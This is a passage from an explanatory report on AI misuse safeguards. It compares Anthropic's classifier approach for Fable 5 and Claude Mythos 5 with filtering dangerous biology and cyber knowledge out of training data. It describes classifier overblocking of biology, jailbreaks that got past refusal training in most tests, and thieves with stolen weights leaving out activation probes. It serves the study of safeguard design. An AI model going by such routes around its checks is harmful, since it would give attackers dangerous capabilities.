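A company can change this kind of safeguard quickly. With Fable 5, Anthropic answered the Amazon report in under three weeks and undid most of the overblocking in biology in two months, without retraining the main model. Sharma and colleagues criticise data filtering for lacking this flexibility. If Anthropic had instead filtered most biology out of Fable 5's training data, it would have had to teach the model the subject afterwards or train it again.

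The first biology classifier made Fable 5 as unhelpful to scientists as Anthropic expects a broad data filter would. But the model still had the knowledge, so Anthropic could restore access to it for most users by changing the classifier, and for selected users by switching the classifier off. It gave vetted security organisations the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers, under the name Claude Mythos 5, and planned similar access for biologists. GRAM and SGTM also aim to allow selective access, but the developer has to plan for it before training.

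Because the classifiers leave the model's full ability in place, it is also still there if they fail. Refusal training is a second barrier, but it stopped only 14% of the jailbreak attempts in the 2025 tests. An attacker who gets past both can use a model that contains thorough knowledge of the subject, which a well-filtered model would lack.

These safeguards don't help once someone else has the weights. Even the probe, which reads the model's activations, is a separate calculation that a thief can leave out. The developer of an open-weight model can still put classifiers on its own hosted service, but someone who wants to misuse the model can download it or use another company's service.

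Anthropic's classifiers can keep a given level of hacking ability away from attackers only until another developer releases a comparable open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, appeared within five months of Mythos 5.
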